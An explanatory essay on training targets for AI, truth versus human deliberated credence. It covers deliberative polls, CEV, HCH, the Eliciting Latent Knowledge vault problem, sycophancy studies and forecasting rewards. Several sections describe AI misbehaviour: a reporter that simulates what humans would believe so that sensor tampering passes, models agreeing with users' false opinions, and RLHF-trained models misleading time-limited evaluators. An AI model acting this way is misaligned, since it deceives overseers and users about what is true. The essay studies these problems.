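Disagreement shrank on nearly every question when people answered the survey twice without deliberating. Deliberation usually reduced disagreement too, often by more than a tenth on the AI questions. But on more than a third of the questions about virtual worlds, people disagreed more after talking. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, about half of which reported that deliberation increased polarisation and half that it reduced it.

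Goyal and colleagues take the extra reversals as a sign that people reconsidered their positions rather than merely drifting towards the middle. The effect appeared on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, but it was small. About a third of pairs reversed without deliberation, and deliberation raised that share by two or three percentage points.

To find out what moved people, the researchers studied a third event, in which 617 participants from American colleges and universities talked in 116 small groups. Language models rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal, whether they included examples or anecdotes, and whether they added anything new. Groups that spoke more favourably of a proposal moved further towards it. When average expressed support was half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's average opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on a scale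 from 0 to 10. When the average score for examples and anecdotes was one point higher than usual, the extra rise was about 1.0. New ideas made no detectable difference. The pattern also held among people who had said nothing about the proposal, so it cannot be explained only by people speaking up after they had already changed their minds.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that people adopt well-reasoned arguments selectively. However, a vivid anecdote can persuade a group even if it does not represent the evidence. If new information really has no effect, that is a problem for using deliberation as a substitute for the truth, because new information should change credences. The researchers note that this finding may be due to a weak measure of novelty. They also did not assign arguments to groups at random.

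Participants were assigned to groups at random, so two people with the same initial views could reach different conclusions because their groups had different members. A poll with 116 groups averages out much of this random variation, but a developer who uses one person's credence after deliberation as a label keeps all of it.

### Idealised deliberation

Real polls last a limited time, and somebody has to decide what goes into the briefing materials. Some AI researchers have instead defined their standard as the result of a much better deliberation that nobody could carry out.

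In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. He illustrated the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, and a helpful friend would see that Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

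The proposal concerns wishes, but the same conditions can define a target credence. A forecasting system would predict the probability that Fred would give to a claim if he met all the conditions. For the claim that the diamond is in box A, knowing more is enough to bring Fred's credence to 0, which matches the truth. For the claim that it is wrong to keep chimpanzees in cages, Fred might know every relevant fact and still be undecided. His credence then depends on the other conditions, such as what sort of person he wishes to be. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky adds that people should be able to consider all the arguments and should know themselves perfectly.

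Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with such a prediction: spread, muddle and distance. Spread means the outcome is unpredictable, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Spread corresponds to the variance of the person's credence, which is the part of the penalty that no forecast can remove. Muddle means the person contradicts herself, as when she refuses a banana if she has one and complains if she doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person she is now.

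The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. As *Indirect normativity* explains, developers specify an AI system's values by referring to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, without listing the values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) attempted a precise version. He believed it was the first exactly specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI system pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. A precise definition is useful even if nobody can calculate the result. People can give a probability of one in ten that some distant digit of pi is a 7 without computing the digit, and a forecasting system could similarly estimate an ideal credence without calculating it.

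Paul Christiano later described a more concrete process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (HCH is a recursive acronym for the title). A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers her questions exactly as she would if she had such a machine. In effect, she can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one way to specify what a person would answer with more thought and resources.

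Suppose the official from the speed-limit example has an hour to give her credence that the limit saved lives. She asks one copy of herself how deaths changed in neighbouring cities, another whether cars became safer over the same period, and eight more about other matters. Each copy also has an hour and can ask ten questions of further copies. With three levels of copies below her, her answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 hours of thought, although nobody has worked for more than one. The target credence is the number she gives.

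HCH has no lowest level. According to the discussion below Christiano's post, exact training would therefore take infinitely many steps, so developers can only approximate HCH. Each step would train a model to predict the results of the previous step, much as in iterated distillation and amplification.

HCH specifies a procedure but doesn't guarantee that the result will be good. Yudkowsky stipulates that the person has considered the arguments, whereas a supporter of HCH has to show that many people working for an hour each can match one person who thinks for a year. Some subjects may not divide into hour-long pieces. If the official needs a month to learn statistics, several hundred copies of her with an hour each may not make up for that month. The copies also share her faults, so if she tends to mistake correlation for causation, they all do. Christiano called HCH a "pretty problematic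 model" of enlightened judgement, but the best precise one he had.

### Does reflection lead to one answer?

These definitions are useful only if reflection has a reasonably definite result, but the result may depend on the order in which a person hears the arguments. The order doesn't matter for a perfect reasoner. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 and sees two pieces of evidence, one four times as likely if the claim is true and the other four times as likely if it is false. They cancel, and she ends at 0.5 whichever she sees first.

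Now suppose she gives less weight to evidence against the side she currently favours, so that a factor of four counts only as a factor of two. If the favourable evidence comes first, her odds rise to 4 to 1 and then fall to 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, she ends at 0.33. Her final credence depends on the order of the evidence, even though she considers all of it either way.

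One reply is to average over many possible orders, which gives the right answer of 0.5 here. But averaging removes only the effect of the order, not the bias itself, so it does not always work. If the favourable evidence is sixteen times as likely when the claim is true, and the unfavourable evidence is as before, a perfect reasoner ends at 0.8. The biased person ends at 0.89 or 0.5, depending on the order, and the average is 0.69.

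A better reply is that someone who thinks long enough will notice that the order should not matter and correct for it. This is plausible for factual claims, where she can use the rules of probability to find what went wrong. It is harder for values, because there is no formula for working out which sequence was the right one. Joe Carlsmith points out that people often acquire their values by chance, from whom they happen to meet and which books they read first.

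People who start from different views may also fail to converge if they disagree about what the evidence means. When they agree on that, shared evidence can overcome even large differences. If one person starts at 0.9 and another at 0.1, and both see evidence that is a thousand times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, they end at 0.9999 and 0.991. But someone who trusts the transport department will take its report of fewer deaths as evidence that the speed limit works, while someone who believes the department invents such reports will not change her mind. Further reports from the same department will only widen the gap between them.

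In the discussion of *CEV*, an essay on Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant argues that greater idealisation makes agreement harder, because people differ most in how they imagine their better selves. The participant suggests finding out what people agree on now and idealising only that. This would make agreement easier to find but would also build in the mistakes people share today.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI system should act where people's idealised wishes agree and keep options open where they do not. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a mild and confused preference held by 60% of people might count for less than a strong and clear one held by 10%.

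A forecasting system could likewise report how people would divide. Yudkowsky imagines a system that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would accept some proposition after ideal reflection. This is more informative than an average credence, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone is unsure or that half the people are certain of each answer. But such a system would give no verdict on the questions that divide people most, though it might still rule out some answers. Carlsmith, for example, expects that his possible idealised selves would disagree about a great deal, but that almost none would want to use their resources to torture cats.

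### Can reflection make judgement worse?

A person might reflect for a long time, reach a stable conclusion and still end up with worse judgement than before. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. A definition of ideal reflection has to either include reading the book or exclude it, and her stable opinion is no basis for choosing, because it depends on whether she reads the book.

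Factual claims are easier, since there is a fact to check them against. If a speaker convinces an audience that two plus two is five, we know he has misled them, even if they are content with their new belief. When a claim is hard to verify, a developer could at least test the speaker's methods on questions with known answers.

Yudkowsky's measure of distance suggests that a system with a credence target should rely less on predictions whose supporting arguments the person cannot yet understand. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. On that basis, he would stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have, but he would not make them fill their lives with cheesecake. A prediction we cannot follow may thus justify avoiding an irreversible step but not taking one. While finishing the paper, Yudkowsky came to doubt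 that such rules belonged in the system's initial design, because they could make a poor design harder to replace.

Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the final result and approve or reject it. But better judgement can look like corruption to someone who lacks it. An American from 1800 would have found much of America in 2000 appalling, and Yudkowsky observes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might have rejected the abolition of slavery after seeing where it led. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary.

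Reflection might also fail because it takes people too far from the conditions they are used to. An AI system can work well on data like its training data and fail on anything else, and the computer scientist Wei Dai has raised the same concern about people. Human judgement developed in conversation with other humans, at human speed. Under Yudkowsky's conditions, people would think as fast as an AI system and consider every argument, including ones far more persuasive than anything a human has written. Nobody knows whether their judgement would remain sound. Even ordinary conditions can be a problem, because people whose social circle rewards loyalty may want to protect their views from further reflection, and an idealisation that respected this wish would preserve their mistakes.

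One way to reduce the risks of reflection is to idealise less. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and observe everything, but is not much more intelligent than he is and cannot alter its own mind. He trusts this version more than one with a brain the size of a galaxy. HCH has a similar advantage, since each copy of the person does an ordinary hour's work. But people are not ordinarily one of a thousand copies answering isolated questions for a stranger's purpose, and a question could contain manipulative text. A modest idealisation also corrects fewer mistakes, so developers would have to give up some of the benefits of reflection.

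### Who chooses the idealisation?

The developer first has to choose a procedure. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* asks where an extrapolation should start, what process it should follow, and on what basis anyone could decide. Carlsmith examines several answers to the last question and finds problems with all of them.

The developer could look for a procedure for reflection that is best for everyone, such as giving each person all the relevant facts. But a fully informed person may still have conflicting desires, and the facts do not settle which she should keep. The developer could instead follow each person's own preferences about how to reflect. But people have conflicting preferences about that too, and some would choose procedures that keep them ignorant forever. Using the procedure that a person would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like asking a divided group to select a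 voting system by using the best voting system. This standard also rules out very little, because a person who has been brainwashed may sincerely recommend the process that brainwashed her.

Yudkowsky accepts that programmers must choose a starting procedure, and that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones. He replies that they need only choose one good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer. The system would then switch to the preferred procedure. He compares this with an AI system that improves its own code, which has to work fairly well before it can make itself better. He would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts. If they tried sixteen and kept the one whose results they liked best, the outcome would reflect their wishes instead of humanity's.

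For factual claims, developers can choose the procedure that does best on questions with known answers, whether or not anyone approves of it. Ethics has no agreed set of answers for such a test. Developers who borrow methods from science, such as preferring simple theories, may have no reason to trust them in ethics. Scientists have reason to prefer simple theories because these have often turned out to be true, but it is unclear why a simple moral theory should be better than a complicated one.

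### Moral questions

A deliberated credence is a substitute for a truth value when the claim is factual, but philosophers disagree about whether moral claims, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep chimpanzees in cages, have truth values.

Moral realists believe that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what people conclude after deliberating. *The despair of normative realism bot* sets out a demanding form of this view, which holds that moral judgements are true only if there are facts beyond those of the natural world, and that such facts exist. If the realists are right, deliberation is evidence about the answer. Suppose that careful groups accept 70% of true moral claims and 40% of false ones. If a claim starts at a probability of 0.5 and such a group accepts it, its probability rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.20) ≈ 0.64. If groups accept true and false claims equally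 often, the probability stays at 0.5.

Nobody can measure these rates without already knowing which moral claims are true. There is some reason to think deliberation helps, since it can expose factual errors, contradictions and exceptions that people make in their own favour. Many also point to the abolition of slavery as a case where argument led people to a better view, although calling it better relies on our current views. Sceptics reply that if moral facts have no effect on the physical world, evolution and upbringing would have given us the same intuitions whatever those facts were, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if human reflection led to them. Realists often answer that numbers have no physical effects either, yet people reason about them reliably. But proofs bring mathematicians to agreement, and deliberating groups have nothing comparable.

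A developer who accepts moral realism would probably still have to train the system on the credences people reach after deliberation, because nothing better is available. But she would regard those credences as fallible, and would want the system to report its own credence alongside its prediction of what people will conclude, since the system might be right if the two differed.

On some views that reject independent moral facts, what is good for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. Her deliberated view then makes the answer correct, rather than just being evidence for it. In the notation of the first section, T is defined as H*, so the gap E[H* − T | X] is zero. Other philosophers deny that moral claims have truth values, which leaves credences or attitudes as the only possible target. On either view, the developer's choice of a form of deliberation matters even more,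 because no outside standard can show that it was wrong.

Using human deliberation as the standard can also be circular. Suppose "good" means whatever a fully informed person would believe to be good, and such a person asks herself whether pleasure is good. By that definition, it is good if she believes it is, which does not help her decide. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to make a choice instead of predicting one.

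Yudkowsky also worries that if people always asked a machine what they would conclude, they might stop working out answers for themselves, and their idealised selves would know no method except asking the machine. He therefore thinks the system should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning. A forecasting system that announced everyone's future moral conclusions could likewise weaken the deliberation it forecasts. Hiding the forecasts from some people, as a check on belief steering, would also keep some of that deliberation independent.

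A minority may also have good reason to fear the majority's deliberated view. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of humanity might, even after ideal reflection, vote to exclude the other 20% from any say in the future. One reader objected that some rights should hold whatever the majority thinks. Yudkowsky replied that an AI system can learn about such rights only from people, and that programmers who wrote in their own list would take over a decision that belongs to humanity. He expected that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. The reader's objection is strongest if there are moral facts, because the majority could then be mistaken about them. Without such facts, the minority can still resist, but it cannot appeal to a truth that the majority has missed.

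Most political questions involve both facts and values, and a developer can give the two parts different targets. Suppose that, after reflection, a voter would have an 80% chance of supporting monthly grants of $1,000 if they left employment unchanged, and a 30% chance if they reduced it. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the grants would reduce employment, while an AI system trained on the results of past trials estimates a 40% chance. Her estimate gives a predicted chance of support of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the system's gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Her values are the same in both calculations. If the system is right about employment, a developer who trained it only on her stated support would teach it her factual mistake along with her values.

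## Models that learn what people believe in place of what is true

A system trained only on labels that are certainly correct may still learn to report people's credences, including their mistakes, instead of the truth. A developer could drop every question on which people might be wrong and keep those that anyone can check. On those questions, the truth matches what people would conclude, so the labels do not determine which of the two the system learns to predict.

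Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a story about a diamond in a vault to work through this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The title refers to getting an AI system to report what it knows about things that people cannot observe for themselves.

### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system uses the predictor to test many plans, then carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A plan that ends with a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens may look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

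The predictor must take the photograph into account somewhere in its computations, or it could not predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on simple scenarios in which a weaker AI operates the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. Some of these scenarios include tampering, but only of an obvious kind.

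Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's computations and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the plan and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond on its pedestal?"

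| What happens | What the camera shows | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief holds up a crooked photograph and takes the diamond | A photograph with visible edges | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake image and takes the diamond | The diamond | None | No | Yes |

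Both reporters get a perfect score on the first three scenarios, and adding more scenarios like them would not separate the two. They differ only in the last, which the developers left out of the training data because people would have labelled it wrongly. In the notation of the first section, the direct translator reports P(T = 1 | X) and the human simulator reports E[H | X]. The developers wanted the truth target, but they chose questions on which H equals T, so their labels fit the credence target equally well. If the system then picks plans for which a human simulator answers "yes", it will favour any tampering good enough to fool people.

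Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator an advantage. Suppose people label 10,000 scenarios and get five wrong, each time because of the same optical illusion. The human simulator reproduces all five mistakes and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator loses points for five true answers. Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with this by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, having another AI system point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that do most to push training towards the human simulator. If 10,000 labels were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. But even with perfect labels, both reporters would get the same score.

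Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, such as overlooking one type of bug in long files, every model that does as well as possible in training reproduces them. If she makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, training may produce either an honest model or one that simulates her. So no training method that depends only on a model's answers can guarantee an honest model.

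The second result shows that the wrong model is possible, but not how likely it is. The theorems also define a capable system as one that behaves optimally under every possible change in its environment, which no real system does. They do not rule out methods that examine how a model reaches its answers.

### More and better labels

Developers could also try to label harder scenarios. Christiano and colleagues first suppose that a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the other people. She labels the footage herself, since she knows what she did. Say the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives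 the right one.

However, another reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match every label the operator gives, but it would still fail if the vault's AI exploited a property of transistors that no person knows about.

People could learn about transistors with the help of AI assistants. The labels would then reflect the best understanding that people can reach with help, much like a deliberated credence. Christiano and colleagues assume that debate and iterated amplification work as intended, and conclude that a gap may still remain between what the predictor knows and what people can learn. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a neural network to reduce its errors. For some subjects, this may take far fewer resources than research that people can follow. For example, training a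 model to explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation than training one only to predict the shape. If the developers lack the resources to produce the explanations, a reporter that simulates the best-informed people their resources allow will fit all the labels but leave out what only the predictor knows.

Each improvement reduces the number of tricks that would fool the labellers. If the vault's AI could tamper with the sensors in 1,000 ways, ordinary observers might recognise 500 of them, operators 700 and people with AI assistants 950. The remaining 50 are only 5%, but the system searches for plans that the reporter approves, and a plan that loses the diamond can pass only if it uses one of those 50. The harm may therefore shrink much more slowly than the number of tricks that people miss.

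### Two penalties and their counterexamples

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, developers can add a penalty that depends on how a reporter arrives at its answers. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties, and their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a contest in early 2022 to find more. The contest received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the center's *ELK prize results*. The researchers reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible case in which it would select the human simulator, so a rejected proposal may still work for many real systems.

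One penalty the developers could use depends on how much of the predictor's computation a reporter needs. The predictor first computes what the thief does and only later what the camera shows. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rest of the footage, because a clue might appear at the end, such as a tear in the screen that hides the empty pedestal.

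The counterexample is a cautious thief who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undetermined. A reporter that answers "yes" at this point uses less computation than one that waits to determine whether he takes it, so it receives a smaller penalty. This can happen whenever people's beliefs are settled before the facts are.

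Sam Marks, an entrant in the contest, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change suddenly when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. In one example, a thief raises a screen showing the diamond in front of a camera that records a frame every tenth of a second. If the screen takes 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 seconds to go up, at least one frame catches it moving. If it takes 0.06 seconds, it can go up entirely between two frames. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" in all five cases. The human simulator answers "no" in the first four and "yes" in the fifth, although the fifth theft hardly differs from the fourth.

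The proposal works only if small changes in the predictor's internal state correspond to small changes in the vault. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them would barely change the predictor's state but could describe a very different vault, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly. The Alignment Research Center gave the proposal a prize but found no definition of continuity that avoids this problem. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%.

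### Language models that repeat and agree

Language models learn from text that people wrote and ratings that people gave, so they can learn what people believe in place of what is true. The benchmark TruthfulQA (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, was an early test of this. Its 817 questions invite answers based on common misconceptions and superstitions, for example about what happens to someone who breaks a mirror. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model that predicts human text more accurately can also reproduce human errors more accurately. Scientist AI, a later design, is meant to prevent this by separating statements from facts in its training data. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest because its questions have been public for five years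 and newer models may have learned the answers from the internet.

A model can also adapt its answers to the individual user's beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. In a dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a user asks a model for an important insight and is impressed when it answers that people she already dislikes cause all the world's problems.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which users stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Models also abandon correct answers when users keep objecting, and the errors then compound over the conversation, according to research summarised in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026).

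Some of these changes of answer may be reasonable. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to answer A and 0.4 to answer B, and a user who is right 70% of the time says B. By Bayes' rule, the model's credence in A should fall to

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39,

so it should switch to B. If it had started at 0.95, its credence should fall only to 0.89, and it should keep its answer. Counting every switch as sycophancy would therefore penalise models for learning from what users tell them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research finding that attempts to suppress sycophancy can impair this kind of rational updating. But caution does not explain everything, since another 2025 study, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also describes, found that models move further towards users' beliefs than Bayes' rule would justify.

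Training on approval probably contributes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Training models to be warm may have a similar effect. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), which reports that such training can make models less accurate and more sycophantic.

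Evaluators may also approve of wrong answers because they cannot see what is wrong. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment that closely resembles the vault. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people rate videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared from the camera's angle to be holding it, so people rewarded it. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Training on human approval made their models better at convincing evaluators who had limited time, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

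In these cases, the raters made mistakes during training, and Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable system will copy such mistakes. The cases are weaker evidence about a reporter trained only on correct labels. The researchers could also recognise the wrong answers because they knew the right ones, whereas a human simulator does the most harm on questions that nobody can check.

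### Reading the truth from a model's internal activity

As a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, for estimating something from these numbers, such as whether the sentence is true. If a model's activations contain information about the truth even when it writes something false, developers could use the probe instead of relying on the text.

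Burns and colleagues (2022) found a way to train such a probe without any truth labels. They gave a model many claims, each together with its negation. Write p for the probability that the probe gives to a claim and q for the probability that it gives to the negation. They chose the weights that minimise the average of

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites this work as evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. It also cites research showing that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that larger models do this better.

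But the formula doesn't refer to truth. A person who is sure that broken mirrors bring bad luck is equally sure that the negation is false, so her credences satisfy both parts of the formula. A probe that reads what a typical person believes could therefore score just as well as one that reads what is true. Training a probe on labelled claims has the same problem, because people can reliably label only the claims they can check.

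*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes on models that had learned to give systematically wrong answers whenever a question contained the name Bob. Simple probes could often recover the right answer, even on questions harder than those used to train them. This is encouraging because a reporter also has to generalise from easy questions to hard ones. However, the models learned the false answers in a short period of extra training, and a model that has learned human misconceptions from the start may store them differently. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier kinds of probe, including that of Burns and colleagues, and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, such as to negated statements.

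More recent research has looked for sycophancy inside models. The 2025 research on users' wrong opinions traced the models' agreement to late stages of their processing, where the user's view overrode facts they had learned. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a paper by Genadi and colleagues (2026), *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, whose title refers to the components that let a model relate different parts of a text. A user could learn from a probe for sycophancy that a model is deferring to her, but not which answer is right. The probe would be of little use when she and the model share the same misconception.

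Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain other models' activations in words. Friedl and colleagues list this among the methods for predicting what a model believes, and suggest getting around their theorem by using such methods to give feedback during training. But developers can check the explanations only when they already know what the activations represent. When they don't, the explaining model might also give the answer that people expect.

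*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes that developers tell the model during training how good its evaluator is, using evaluators that range from poor to good, and afterwards ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In the vault example, the labels might come from an inattentive guard, an attentive guard and the operator. The model would learn how the answers change as the evaluator improves and could continue the trend. This might produce true answers, or only the answers of an extremely attentive person whom the transistor trick would still fool.

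### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré accept that evaluators will make mistakes, and they try to correct for those mistakes afterwards. When evaluators rewarded the robot hand for appearing to hold the ball, they showed that they value grasping. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can credit the reward to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

They describe each behaviour of an AI system by a list of features, such as whether a program works. Write λ for the features a behaviour really has, ε for the features the evaluator believes it has, and R for how much she values each feature. Then

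true value = λ · R and feedback = ε · R,

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its value and adding up the results. The developer observes the feedback, is assumed to know λ and ε, and wants to find R.

Consider a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented scores. An engineer rates programs, valuing a security vulnerability at −5 and a working program at +3. Program A works but has a vulnerability that she misses, so its actual features are λ = (1, 1) but she believes they are ε = (0, 1). She gives it a score of 3, although by her own values it deserves −5 + 3 = −2. The developer can infer from her score that she values working programs at 3, but learns nothing about how she values vulnerabilities. A value of +5 would fit the feedback just as well as −5, and a system trained with +5 would add vulnerabilities on purpose.

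Suppose she also rates program B, which works and has a vulnerability she notices. She gives it −2, so the developer can work out that she values a vulnerability at −2 − 3 = −5. The developer can then lower program A's score from 3 to −2, even though the engineer still hasn't noticed anything wrong with it.

Lang and Forré give a general condition for when such ambiguity remains. Let E be the linear function that turns a set of values R into feedback on everything the evaluator sees, and Λ the one that turns R into the true value of every possible behaviour. Let V be the space of values that the developer considers possible. The kernel of E, written ker(E), contains every change in R that leaves all the feedback the same. They prove that

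ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V).

Ambiguity remains if the evaluator's values could differ in a way that would never affect her feedback but would change the true value of some behaviour. The value of a vulnerability can change in this way with program A alone, but not with both programs, because ker(E) then contains only zero. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the developer can write the real features of every behaviour as a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believes she has seen. This condition is also necessary when the developer has no prior knowledge that narrows down the evaluator's values. The ambiguity can therefore disappear even if the evaluator misses many vulnerabilities, as long as she notices some.

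People sometimes see a thief take the diamond from the vault, so a developer can learn how much they dislike theft. But to apply this to a case with a perfect fake image, she has to know λ, which includes whether the diamond is still there. The theory therefore assumes she already has the information that the reporter was supposed to provide.

Lang and Forré suggest taking λ from the activations of a very capable AI model that has access to the whole behaviour. They would take ε from the same model when it is instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version of it. The developer would fit a weighted sum of the ε activations to people's ratings, then apply the same weights to the λ activations. She would not have to list the evaluator's features, provided that some linear translation from the activations to those features is valid for both λ and ε.

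The paper calls the choice of ε the most speculative part of the proposal. An instruction to think like a person may change what a model writes without changing what its activations represent. An earlier version of the model may miss different things than a person would. The paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal.

A developer could in principle use the same idea to correct human credences before using them as labels, by subtracting whatever error she can predict. But to estimate that error for a hard-to-verify claim, she would need an independent judgement of the evidence, which is usually what she wants the AI system for.

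## Forecasting models scored against real outcomes

When a forecasting question resolves, the outcome gives developers a truth label, which hard-to-verify claims lack. Old news reports contain the outcomes of many thousands of questions, so developers can both train and test a language model on them. In an early attempt, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to imitate the written reasoning behind forecasts that had scored better than the crowd's. Later systems learn directly from the scores.

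### Training on resolved questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, on questions written from old news. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads a news article and writes up to three questions that the article answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.
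2. Another model discards questions without a single clear answer and rewrites any wording that gives the answer away.
3. The forecasting model receives the question, along with related news from at least a month before the resolution date.
4. It writes out its reasoning, an answer and the probability that the answer is right.
5. The training program scores several attempts at the same question and adjusts the model so that the reasoning behind the better attempts becomes more likely.

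About 248,000 articles produced 745,000 questions, and 52,000 of them survived the checks.

Because the answer can be any name or place, the score has to cover both the answer and its probability. If the model states a probability q, it scores 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is right and −q² when it is wrong. If its real credence in the answer is p, it expects

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

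The expected score is highest when the reported probability q equals the model's credence p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and reporting its real credence. But on a hard question where its best guess has a 2% chance of being right, its expected score is at most 0.0004, barely above the zero it would get by reporting q = 0. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, while rewarding correctness alone harmed calibration, so they combined the two rewards.

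Yes-or-no questions allow a simpler reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the negative Brier score, so higher is better. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and forecasts 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average of the four. Training makes attempts with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | On average, if its probability is 0.7 |
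|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.02 |

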